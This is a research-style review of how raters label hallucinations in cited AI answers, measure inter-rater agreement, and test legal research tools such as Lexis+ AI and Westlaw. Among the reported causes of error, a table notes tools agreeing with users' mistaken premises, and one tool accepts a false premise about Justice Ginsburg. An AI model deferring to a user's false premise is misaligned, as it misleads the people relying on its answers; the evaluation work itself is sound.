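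| 3. How does the claim compare with the document? | It contradicts or misrepresents the document | Misgrounded, intrinsic |
| | The document neither supports nor contradicts it | Misgrounded, extrinsic |
| 4. Does the document apply to the question, and is it still valid? | No | Misgrounded, inapplicable source |
| | Yes | Grounded |

The rater also judges separately whether the claim is true. Under Magesh and colleagues' rule, a false claim makes the answer hallucinated, regardless of how the claim is cited.

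Here are three legal examples and three clinical ones. The first comes from Westlaw's tool and the second from Magesh and colleagues' illustration of their labels. The others are invented.

| Claim and cited source | What the rater finds | True? | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A covenant against running a grocery store in a building was found potentially unenforceable. Cites *Doo v. Packwood*. | The court reversed a finding that the covenant was unenforceable | No | Misgrounded, intrinsic | Hallucinated |
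| The Constitution protects same-sex marriage. Cites *Miranda*. | The case is about police warnings | Yes | Misgrounded, extrinsic | Hallucinated |
| Police must tell suspects in custody of their right to silence before questioning them. Cites an invented case. | The case does not exist | Yes | Fabricated citation | Hallucinated |
| Drug A halved the number of relapses. Cites a trial. | The trial tested only drug B | Unknown | Misgrounded, intrinsic | Hallucinated |
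| Children at high risk of allergy should avoid peanuts until age three. Cites American guidance from 2000. | The guidance said so, but doctors now advise early introduction | No | Misgrounded, inapplicable source | Hallucinated |
| Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. Cites nothing. | There is no source to check | Yes | Ungrounded | Incomplete |

Five of the six answers count as hallucinated, but they need different fixes. An automatic search of a case database would catch the invented case, and a check for newer guidance would catch the advice about peanuts. Fixing the answer about *Doo* would require a system that can distinguish a court's own decision from the ruling under review.

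The answer about drug A is a borderline case. It is intrinsic by the 2020 definition and by the table, because it misrepresents the trial, but extrinsic by Ji and colleagues' test, because a trial of drug B can't contradict a claim about drug A. A legal answer from Lexis+ AI raises the same problem. It used the name of the "equity clean-up" doctrine, which lets a court hearing a claim for an injunction, for instance, also decide related claims for damages. But it described the "clean hands" doctrine, under which a court refuses to help someone who has acted in bad faith, and the case it cited discusses only that doctrine. A team can defend either label for such errors, but it should choose one in its instructions before rating begins.

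Some sources are also hard to classify as valid or invalid. Magesh and colleagues coded citations to overruled cases as misgrounded, but acknowledge that such cases may still be a useful starting point for a lawyer.

### Clinical labels with grades of severity

Clinicians have used other schemes. In *A Knowledge-Enhanced Platform (MetaSepsisKnowHub) for Retrieval Augmented Generation–Based Sepsis Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), two critical care experts checked 400 answers about sepsis for conflicts with the user's input, the model's earlier text or established knowledge. None of these labels covers an unsupported statement that conflicts with nothing.

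*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed scheme for notes that a model writes from the transcript of a consultation. These notes have no citations to rate, but raters do much the same task of comparing each sentence with a source. Asgari and colleagues found the older labels too broad for clinical work and divided hallucinations into four types. The examples below are based on an invented case in which a smoker has a cough and a sore knee, and the doctor prescribes an inhaler for the cough.

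| Type | Meaning | Invented example | Sentences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The transcript contains no evidence for the statement | "Chest X-ray ordered" | 82 |
| Negation | The note denies a clinically relevant fact | "Patient does not smoke" | 56 |
| Contextual | The note mixes unrelated topics | "Inhaler prescribed for the knee" | 33 |
| Causality | The note gives a cause that nobody stated | "Cough caused by smoking" | 20 |

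Negations are intrinsic errors, and most fabrications are extrinsic. Contextual and causality errors often combine real details from the transcript wrongly, so their label could depend on which paper's definition the rater used. These two types make up 53 of the 191 hallucinated sentences, or 28%.

The scheme also covers omissions, which no hallucination label can capture. Asgari and colleagues sorted these by what the note left out:

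- the current problem
- the patient's medical, medication, family or social history
- the explanation and plan

An error of any type was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment, and otherwise "minor". The team then graded the major errors with a method adapted from the safety assessment of medical devices. One scale measures harm in five steps, from minor to catastrophic, based partly on the number of patients affected. A severe injury with quick recovery is "considerable" if it affects one patient and "major" if it affects several. A second scale measures how often the error occurs, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%). The two grades together give an estimate of risk.

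The study had 18 runs of 25 consultations each, which produced 450 notes. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Fifty doctors rated the notes after passing a test on the procedure. Each note had two raters, who compared it with its transcript, and a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience settled their disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
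| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a study that counted only hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors. Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were far more common.

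The overall rates don't describe any one system, because most runs tested a different prompt or procedure, one began with a deliberately bad note, and in another, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from its product, so the company had an interest in the results.

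The labels helped the team choose between prompts. When the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, it produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 under a structured prompt without this step, so the team dropped the extraction step. A later version of the structured prompt reduced major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. With only 25 notes per run, the fall in hallucinations could easily be due to chance, but the fall in omissions is more convincing.

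### How detailed the labels should be

Detailed labels show where a system fails, which an overall hallucination rate does not. Asgari and colleagues found an overall rate of 1.47%, with major hallucinations most common in the plan, the part of a note that sets out what colleagues and patients should do next. They worried most about negations, many of which were also in the plan and contradicted what the doctor and patient had said.

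Raters apply broad labels more consistently than narrow ones. Maynez and colleagues measured agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their annotators reached 0.67 to 0.73 when labelling words as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic, and 0.88 to 0.91 when judging whether a summary was true, depending on the source of the summary. Part of the difference may be because annotators also had to decide which words to mark in the first task.

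Merging labels hides some disagreements between raters. If one of Magesh and colleagues' raters calls an answer incorrect and another calls it misgrounded, both have counted it as a hallucination, so their disagreement doesn't appear in the results. This is fine for comparing products, but it would be a problem for a developer who wanted to know whether to fix the statement or the citation.

Detailed labels also leave few errors in each category. Asgari and colleagues found 20 causality errors in 18 runs, far too few to tell whether a new prompt made them rarer. Comparing systems by type of error therefore takes many more answers than comparing their overall error rates.

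Labels that describe only the text don't show how an error affects the reader. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts a hedged extrinsic claim that a user notices and discounts with a confident one that the user acts on. Both get the same label, though only the second is likely to cause harm. Severity grades help, but the doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study graded what would happen if nobody corrected the error, not how likely a reader is to catch it.

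A good compromise is to have raters answer the questions in the decision table, record whether the claim is true, and leave the labels to the researchers. Each question is narrower than a choice among six or seven labels, and a second rater can see which question a disagreement began with. Researchers can then report one broad rate for comparing systems and use the detailed answers to find faults. They can also derive most of the competing labels from the same ratings if raters note separately whether a claim contradicts its source or only misrepresents it. The exception is "extrinsic" in Bang and colleagues' sense, which researchers could not assign without access to the model's training data.

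## Measuring agreement between raters

Two experts who rate the same answers will label some of them differently. To measure how often, researchers have a second person rate at least part of the sample without seeing the first person's labels. If the two often disagree about which answers are wrong, a difference of a few points between systems' scores may only reflect who rated the answers.

Most researchers don't report how well their raters agreed. One review of health-care systems, *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, found a measure of agreement in only 26 of the 94 studies that used human raters. Readers of the other 68 can't tell how much the results would change with different raters.

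### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that both raters labelled the same way. But raters can agree by luck. If two people each called 97% of claims "supported" without reading them, they would still agree about 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

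Suppose two raters check whether the cited sources support 100 claims.

| | Second rater: supported | Second rater: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: supported | 95 | 2 | 97 |
| First rater: unsupported | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

They agree on 96 claims, so pₒ is 0.96. Chance agreement is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.942. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31.

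If the raters had called half the claims unsupported and still disagreed on four, kappa would have been 0.92. The same raw agreement gives a much lower kappa when one label is rare, which statisticians call the kappa paradox.

The low value is still informative. Between them, the raters called five claims unsupported, but they agreed on only one. A developer who asked each rater for a list of errors to fix would get two quite different lists. This disagreement is hard to see in the raw agreement of 96% because almost all of that agreement comes from claims that neither rater questioned.

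Kappa is less of a problem when every label is common. Magesh and colleagues had a second rater label 48 of their roughly 800 answers and reported a kappa of 0.77. None of their three labels (accurate, incomplete and hallucinated) was rare, so the figure is fairly easy to interpret. But with a sample of only 48, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9, by a rough calculation.

### What Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 change

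Many measures of agreement share kappa's formula and differ only in how they set pₑ, the agreement expected by chance. This value always comes from an assumption about how raters would assign labels if they weren't responding to the items because, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, nobody observes chance agreement directly.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which it estimates from all the raters' labels pooled together. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can count a one-point difference as less serious than a four-point one. But it doesn't solve the problem of rare errors. In the example above, alpha is 0.32, almost the same as kappa.

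Gwet's AC1 uses a different pₑ, based on the assumptions that raters guess only on items they find hard and that a lopsided set of labels is a sign that few items were hard. With two labels, pₑ is 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the share of "supported" among both raters' labels. In the example, pₑ is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or 0.058, and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.058) ÷ (1 − 0.058), or about 0.96.

The next table shows how kappa and AC1 respond to small changes in the ratings of the 100 claims.

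| Claims that both raters call unsupported | Claims on which they disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 3 | 97% | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 5 | 95% | −0.02 | 0.95 |
| 48 | 4 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When errors are rare, kappa can move from 0.31 to 0.56, or to just below zero, if a rater changes their mind about one claim. AC1 changes much less, but it stays at 0.95 even when the raters never mark the same claim as wrong. Kappa is therefore the better warning that raters can't agree on which claims are wrong, although a sample with so few errors is inconclusive. Researchers can get a more reliable figure by having both raters check more claims, including extra ones that are likely to be wrong.

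Some researchers switch to AC1 when kappa is low. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites a warning that this changes what they are measuring and doesn't repair kappa. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four language-model systems searched company filings for the limits set by loan agreements. When the researchers changed the rule for which documents counted, the limits became more common in the data. Kappa rose from 0.822 to 0.834, while AC1 fell from 0.912 to 0.906. These raters were models, but both measures are calculated the same way for people.

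*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1, which is better than reporting only one. A table of counts like the one above would be better still, because readers could calculate any measure from it and see how many errors the measure is based on.

### High agreement with a kappa near zero

The paradox appears in legal research. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to reason about how the European Court of Human Rights would decide freedom of expression cases. The court asks whether the state interfered with that freedom, and whether the interference had a legal basis, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary. Three senior law students trained in the court's case law read 60 answers and marked whether each of these four steps was present.

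The students disagreed on 11 of the 240 steps. Raw agreement averaged 97% across pairs of students, but a version of kappa for three or more raters was 0.14. Raina and colleagues call the low kappa a known artefact. Nearly every step was present, so raters would agree almost as often by chance.

This is correct but incomplete. The published averages also imply that the students marked a step as missing only 13 times out of 720. Those marks were all on the 11 disputed steps, so the three students never all agreed that a step was missing. They clearly agreed that GPT-5.4 usually goes through the steps, but their marks don't reliably show which answers left one out.

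The students also rated how comprehensive each step was on a scale of 1 to 5. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09 because most scores were 4 or 5. All three students still ranked the three prompts in the same order. Average scores can therefore be useful for comparing systems even when scores for individual answers are unreliable.

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had two experts with PhDs in tax law rate a model's summaries of Italian tax judgments. The experts scored the form of 28 summaries from 1 to 5, giving the same score 79% of the time and never differing by more than a point. Kappa was −0.11, but AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales, was 0.98.

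One expert took a point off four summaries and the other took a point off two, but they never marked down the same one. AC2 is still high because the version used here counts a one-point difference on a five-point scale as 94% agreement. If one expert had given every summary a 4 and the other had given every summary a 5, AC2 would have been 0.88. The 0.98 shows that both experts thought the summaries were well written, but not that they could agree on which were better.

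### Which judgements raters agree on

Raters tend to agree more when they compare two texts than when they decide what is true. Kim and colleagues measured agreement separately for each judgement in their study of medical answers. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, did the same for a chatbot that answers university students' questions about postponing exams. Three raters scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness, meaning how well the university's documents support the answer.

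| Study | Judgement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Does the cited reference match this retrieved passage? | 0.926 |
| Kim and colleagues | Does the passage support this must-have statement? | 0.757 |
| Kim and colleagues | Does the answer contain this must-have statement? | 0.742 |
| Kim and colleagues | Is this statement in the answer factual? | 0.512 |
| Farinas and colleagues | Is the answer grounded? | 0.894 |
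| Farinas and colleagues | Is the answer correct? | 0.687 |

Matching a reference to a passage mostly means comparing titles, sources and text. To judge factuality, Kim and colleagues' raters had to compare a statement with the expert answer or with established medical knowledge and decide whether it was plausible, which two doctors can easily disagree about. The 95% intervals for agreement, 0.906 to 0.944 for matching and 0.372 to 0.636 for factuality, are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

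Rare labels explain part of the low alpha for factuality, which was 0.512. Most statements were factual, and if about nine in ten were, that alpha would correspond to raw agreement of about 91%. But matches between references and passages were also rare, because raters compared each reference with 16 passages, and alpha for that task was still 0.926. Lack of training is also an unlikely explanation, because the more senior group of raters judged factuality.

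In Farinas and colleagues' study, the raters all agreed on groundedness for 35 of 39 answers and on correctness for 24 of 43. Four answers had no groundedness score because the system blocked those questions before retrieval. Most disagreements about correctness were between scores of 1 and 2, which suggests that the raters could recognise a bad answer but differed on how good an answer had to be for full marks.

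The tax-law experts also agreed more on citations than on analysis. For the legal issues they both examined, one expert listed 67 relevant citations and the other 69, and 66 were on both lists. In 20 judgments, one expert found 47 issues and the other 37.

The high agreement on groundedness may not carry over to legal work. Farinas and colleagues' raters checked only whether the documents supported an answer. Lawyers judging groundedness in the legal sense must also decide whether a case governs the question, so they may well agree less often.

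### Why raters disagree

To find out why a coefficient is low, researchers have to read the items on which the raters disagreed. The raters may have been careless or held different views, or the rules may have been vague.

Careless mistakes tend to be scattered, and many fall on easy items. A careless rater may also label the same item differently when shown it again. Practice before the real task helps. Kim and colleagues gave their raters written rules, worked examples and live meetings to compare judgements. If several people rate the same items, the team can also see whether one of them disagrees with the others unusually often, and retrain or replace that person.

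Vague rules produce disagreements that cluster around the boundary between two scores. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) graded AI models for analysing maps and satellite images. The largest disagreements were about how easy the models were to obtain and run, and all of them were between levels 2 and 3 of the scale. The raters agreed on the boundary between those levels before grading the remaining models. Farinas and colleagues' splits between 1 and 2 look similar, and a sharper definition of full marks might have prevented some of them. One of their raters was also stricter about correctness, giving an average score of 1.14, while the others averaged 1.28 and 1.30.

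Piccioli and colleagues tested their rules in two rounds. The experts first read ten judgments together, discussed the unclear cases and agreed on how to score. They then rated ten more separately, compared the results and used the remaining differences to write the final rules. The separate round was essential because two people who discuss every case can reach the same answer even if the written rules wouldn't help anyone else do so.

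Despite this preparation, the experts listed different numbers of legal issues. Piccioli and colleagues, who had deliberately left some room for interpretation in their definition of an issue, treated the difference as a limit on how well a model can be expected to match either expert. But every issue on the shorter list was also on the longer one, so the experts seem to have disagreed less about the law than about what deserves a separate entry. More training might have made their lists agree, but only by teaching both experts the same convention.

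Raters are more likely to disagree for good reasons when the task itself is uncertain. Kim and colleagues asked two dermatology residents to judge the diagnoses that models suggested from the notes of 40 patients. Kappa was 0.50 on one criterion and 0.45 on the other. Two competent doctors can read the same notes and disagree about which diagnoses are reasonable, and clearer instructions won't change that. It then makes sense to report each rater's results separately, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on whose view they accept.

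Researchers can also reduce the effect of rater disagreement on comparisons between systems. In Kim and colleagues' main study, one rater judged all four answers to a given question, so a strict rater penalised every system equally on that question. This works for ranking systems, but the error rates still depend on how strict the raters were.

### What adjudication leaves out

When raters disagree, someone usually has to choose a final label, a step called adjudication. The raters may discuss the item until they agree, or a more senior expert may decide, as an attending dermatologist did for the 40 patients. Adjudication corrects slips well, since a rater who overlooked a sentence will usually accept the correction. If the raters disagreed because a rule is vague, adjudication settles the label for that item, but the rule stays unclear for the next one unless the team writes the decision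 down. If they have a real difference of opinion, the final label reflects only the view of the senior expert or the more persuasive rater.

Agreement has to be calculated from the labels raters gave before adjudication, because the discussion is designed to end in full agreement. Both *Move Fast and Mend Things* and Kim and colleagues report agreement before adjudication.

Many studies lack the resources to adjudicate everything, or even to have everything rated twice. Kim and colleagues had a second person re-rate a random 972 of 15,970 factuality judgements, about 6%, and kept the first person's labels for all their results. The alpha of 0.512 therefore describes the reliability of the single-rater labels used to calculate the study's factuality rates.

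Adjudication also misses any error that both raters overlooked. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false and each rater catches one error in five, close to the 21% that Cecil and Freedman found for single raters of medical answers. If the raters miss errors independently and raise no false alarms, the results look like this:

| Outcome | False claims |
|---|---|
| Both raters catch the error | 2 |
| Only one rater catches it, so it goes to adjudication | 16 |
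| Neither rater catches it | 32 |

Raw agreement is 98.4% and AC1 is 0.98, but both raters missed 32 of the 50 errors, so even a perfect adjudicator who sees only the disagreements won't correct them. Kappa is only 0.19, which is some sign of a problem. Real raters probably do worse, because they tend to overlook the same difficult errors.

No measure of agreement can detect an error that every rater makes. As *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* explains, such an error produces the same labels as a correct judgement. The adjudicator therefore also needs to check some items on which the raters agreed, as Cecil and Freedman did with their planted errors.

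### When raters share a bias

Raters can also agree because they are all impressed by the same irrelevant feature. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators rated answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They tended to treat longer answers and more references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. In one case, a chatbot recommended cherry blossom festivals to a traveller who could visit Japan only in mid-May, when most of the blossom is over. The evaluators rarely objected to such misplaced information, and they often treated extra detail as a benefit.

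Evaluators also confused the qualities they were supposed to rate separately. Some judged correctness by how detailed or up to date an answer was, and groundedness by its depth. When a chatbot planned a journey without giving a train timetable, one evaluator gave the answer the lowest score for relevance, another a middle score and the third the highest.

Raters who gave identical scores could still disagree. All three gave the same score to an answer about AI in Portuguese schools, but one thought the answer was out of date, another incomplete and the third off topic. A coefficient would count this as perfect agreement. Asking raters for a reason with each score reveals such cases.

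The evidence is limited because the study is mainly qualitative and reports no agreement coefficients. The evaluators were members of the research team who worked on communication technology, not lawyers or clinicians rating answers in their own field. The chatbots' answers also differed in more than length and references, so the study can't show how much either feature raised the scores. Still, the finding is plausible, and it matters for grounded answers because systems that cite sources tend to produce long replies with many citations.

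In the third round, the evaluators answered simpler yes/no questions about errors instead of giving scores from 1 to 5, but they still interpreted the same answers differently. A more direct test would be to give raters two versions of an answer that differ only in the number of irrelevant references. If they score the version with more references higher for correctness, they have a bias that no agreement coefficient would have revealed.

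## What lawyers found when they rated legal research tools

Legal publishers began selling AI research tools in late 2023 and promoted retrieval as the solution to hallucinations. A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised hallucination-free citations. Neither company published evidence. Magesh and colleagues ran the first public test of these products in spring 2024 and scored every answer by hand, using their own knowledge of the law.

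### The 2024 test of three commercial tools

The team put together 202 questions in four categories:

- 80 on general legal research, such as what the four factors of fair use are in copyright law
- 70 whose answers depend on the place or the date, such as whether private parties in the Eighth Circuit can sue under one section of the Voting Rights Act
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a Colorado case holding the opposite of what a Colorado court had held
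- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote a given opinion

Forty questions came unchanged from a bar exam course and an existing set of legal test questions. The team wrote or adapted the other 162.

The team pasted each question into the products by hand and started a new conversation every time. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles about legal practice written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers. For comparison, the team put the same questions to GPT-4, which had no documents to search. They instructed it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have produced guesses where it would otherwise have declined to answer.

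In the table, accurate answers are correct and grounded, incomplete ones are refusals or lack citations, and hallucinated ones are incorrect or misgrounded. "Complete" answers are rated accurate or hallucinated.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers | Average length in words, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% | 219 |
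| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% | 175 |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% | Not reported |

The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, against 43% for GPT-4. The 17% for Ask Practical Law AI is misleadingly low because the tool gave incomplete answers to most of the questions. Among complete answers, both Thomson Reuters products hallucinated about as often as GPT-4. GPT-4 also answered more questions accurately than either of them.

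Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, but length probably explains only part of its high hallucination rate. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's, with no change in its own risk of error per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination, still well below Westlaw's 44%. Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers and had a slightly higher rate than Westlaw.

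The number of hallucinated answers also varied with the type of question.

| Questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80) | 16 | 27 | 11 | 34 |
| Place or date (70) | 13 | 29 | 18 | 34 |
| False premise (22) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Simple facts (30) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 17 |

GPT-4 hallucinated on only two of the questions with false premises, and Ask Practical Law AI on only one, although it gave incomplete answers to 20. The team took one mistaken premise from an old Supreme Court case and asked Lexis+ AI whether a six-year time limit applied to certain retaliation claims. Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the section of the law that Congress had since amended.

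Westlaw's tool hallucinated on nine of 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the fair use factors, while GPT-4 hallucinated on one and Lexis+ AI on none. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so retrieval, or the longer answers that came with it, may have caused errors on questions that the model could mostly answer correctly without retrieval.

Magesh and colleagues also looked for the likely causes of each hallucination by comparing the answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. A hallucination could have several causes.

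| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Relied on a source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoned wrongly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A bar exam question about a plane crash shows how retrieval can fail in law. The question was whether a court should grant the airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit. The legal issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. To find relevant documents, the tool would first have had to identify that issue from the facts.

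Westlaw's tool often retrieved useful documents and then misinterpreted them. This is only a likely explanation for its errors, because the tools listed the documents they retrieved but not the passages the model received.

### How the tools misread real cases

Anyone with legal training would notice some of the errors without opening a source. Magesh and colleagues report an answer from Westlaw's tool which claimed that a Nebraska court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision on federal law that no state court can reverse. Most of the published examples are much harder to spot.

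Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of the holding in *Robers v. United States*. Robers had obtained mortgages by fraud, and the banks took the houses and later sold them. A person convicted of such a fraud must repay what the victim lost, minus the value of "any part" of the property the victim has recovered. The tool answered that when a bank receives the house, that counts as getting back part of its loan.

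The Supreme Court held the opposite. The property the banks had lost was money, so the houses did not count as a return of any of it until the banks sold them. Under this interpretation, the offender owes more if house prices fall before the sale. A rater who searched the opinion for "any part" and "collateral" would find both, but would have to read on to see which interpretation the Court accepted.

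Westlaw's tool also attributed to the Tenth Circuit an argument that the court had rejected. The defendant in *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had argued that a whole section of federal sentencing law was unconstitutional. The court's opinion discussed *Haymond*, an earlier case in which the Supreme Court had found one application of one subsection unconstitutional.

The tool seems to have combined the defendant's broad argument with the narrow result in *Haymond* and attributed the mixture to the Tenth Circuit. A rater therefore has to work out who is speaking in each passage, which court decided the point and how much of the law its decision covered. A lawyer who relied on the answer might tell a client that the whole section was invalid.

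In a third kind of error, the tool cites no case for the rater to check. When asked about the equity clean-up doctrine, Westlaw's tool stated the rule correctly and cited a source for it, but then added an exception without a citation. The exception's wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, in a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point.

Magesh and colleagues saw this pattern repeatedly. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case that Westlaw's citator marks as no longer good law. If so, omitting the case also removes the clue that would have shown readers the statement was wrong. The team could not examine how the product works to confirm this.

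### Which product, and which questions

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not test AI-Assisted Research. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the study compared LexisNexis's general research tool with a Thomson Reuters product limited to practice guides. The "nearly zero" claim that the researchers disputed was also about AI-Assisted Research, not the product they had tested.

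Critics objected particularly to one example, in which Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise of a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. She had actually joined the majority. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the tool attributed the supposed dissent to her views on international copyright. Greg Lambert, who manages research services at a law firm, put the same question to AI-Assisted Research and got a correct answer. His test shows that the products differed, but it doesn't affect the percentages, because the question was a trial run, not one of the 202.

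Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. It gave the researchers access after the first version of their study appeared, and they added results for the tool within weeks. AI-Assisted Research was more accurate than the company's Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated about twice as often.

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied in a post for Thomson Reuters that the product was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study found more errors partly because it included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. He conceded that the product could be more explicit about its limits.

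Unusual questions did not raise Westlaw's hallucination rate in the study. Without the questions that had false premises or asked for simple facts, the rate rises from 33% to 37%. On the 50 most textbook-like questions (bar exam problems, established rules and well-known doctrines), it is 38%. Customers may still ask easier questions than these. The company may also have graded more leniently, since the post does not define accuracy, whereas Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement, however minor. Nobody can tell how much each of these explains the difference between the company's figure and the study's without seeing the company's questions and grading rules.

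In a later article, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) preferred "errors" and "inaccuracies" to "hallucinations", which people often take to mean only fabrication. The ten Westlaw examples that the researchers published lend his preference some support, since nine involve real decisions, wrongly described, and only one involves an invented text. But a lawyer who cites a real case for the opposite of what the court held is hardly better off than one who cites an invented case.

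LexisNexis told LawSites that its own analysis found a much lower hallucination rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April, after the tests. It also publicised the favourable comparison with its rival. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis restated its promise as linked citations free of hallucinations, "not perfection". The study's main criticism, however, was of how the tool used the linked documents.

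The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, since these are where lawyers most need research, to test whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination. The best tool still gave 34 hallucinated answers, which is enough to show that retrieval had not solved it. They did not present their percentages as an estimate of how often lawyers meet errors in daily work.

The sample gives only rough estimates. By a rough calculation, the true hallucination rate on questions like these could be anywhere from 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and from 26% to 39% for Westlaw. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two tools is probably real. The difference may not have lasted, because the products were changing during testing.

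Two details of the method could have inflated the rates, but neither had much effect. The team reworded some questions after registering them, mostly for clarity. Without those questions, the rates would be 16% for Lexis+ AI and 31% for Westlaw. The raters also applied *The Bluebook*, the standard American guide to legal citation, so strictly that a missing court name made an answer incorrect. Dropping all ten questions about citation format changes each rate by less than a percentage point.

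### What lawyers found in newer tools

*VLAIR* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested later products. The company collected 200 questions from law firms, along with reference answers and the sources that a good answer should cite. In July 2025, it put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool that did not involve generative AI.

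Lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people scored each answer, and a third person checked every score of zero. Accuracy, rated from 0 to 3, made up 50% of the total score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

The four AI products had total scores between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist tools scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources, which suggests that a legal database still helped. Because ChatGPT searched the web by default, all four products could look up sources. The results therefore give little evidence of how a model performs without documents, which is how GPT-4 was tested in 2024.

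The lawyers lost many points because their answers were brief. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over non-profit organisations and trade associations. The reference answer gave the general rule and several exceptions. The lawyers cited the statute and one case without explaining the exceptions, and scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80% or more. The scoring was based on completeness, though a busy client might prefer the lawyers' answer.

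Another question asked whether California law gives a remedy when "a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers knew the field well enough to recognise this as a question about securities, and they scored 100%. The AI products scored from 3% to 80%, and some answered it as a question about real estate.

Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that when the lawyers did better, they led by an average of nine points. These figures imply an average lead for AI of at least 21 points, but the total scores differ by only five to nine. One explanation is that Vals AI compared the lawyers with the best AI product on each question, which would favour AI because the best product could change from one question to the next.

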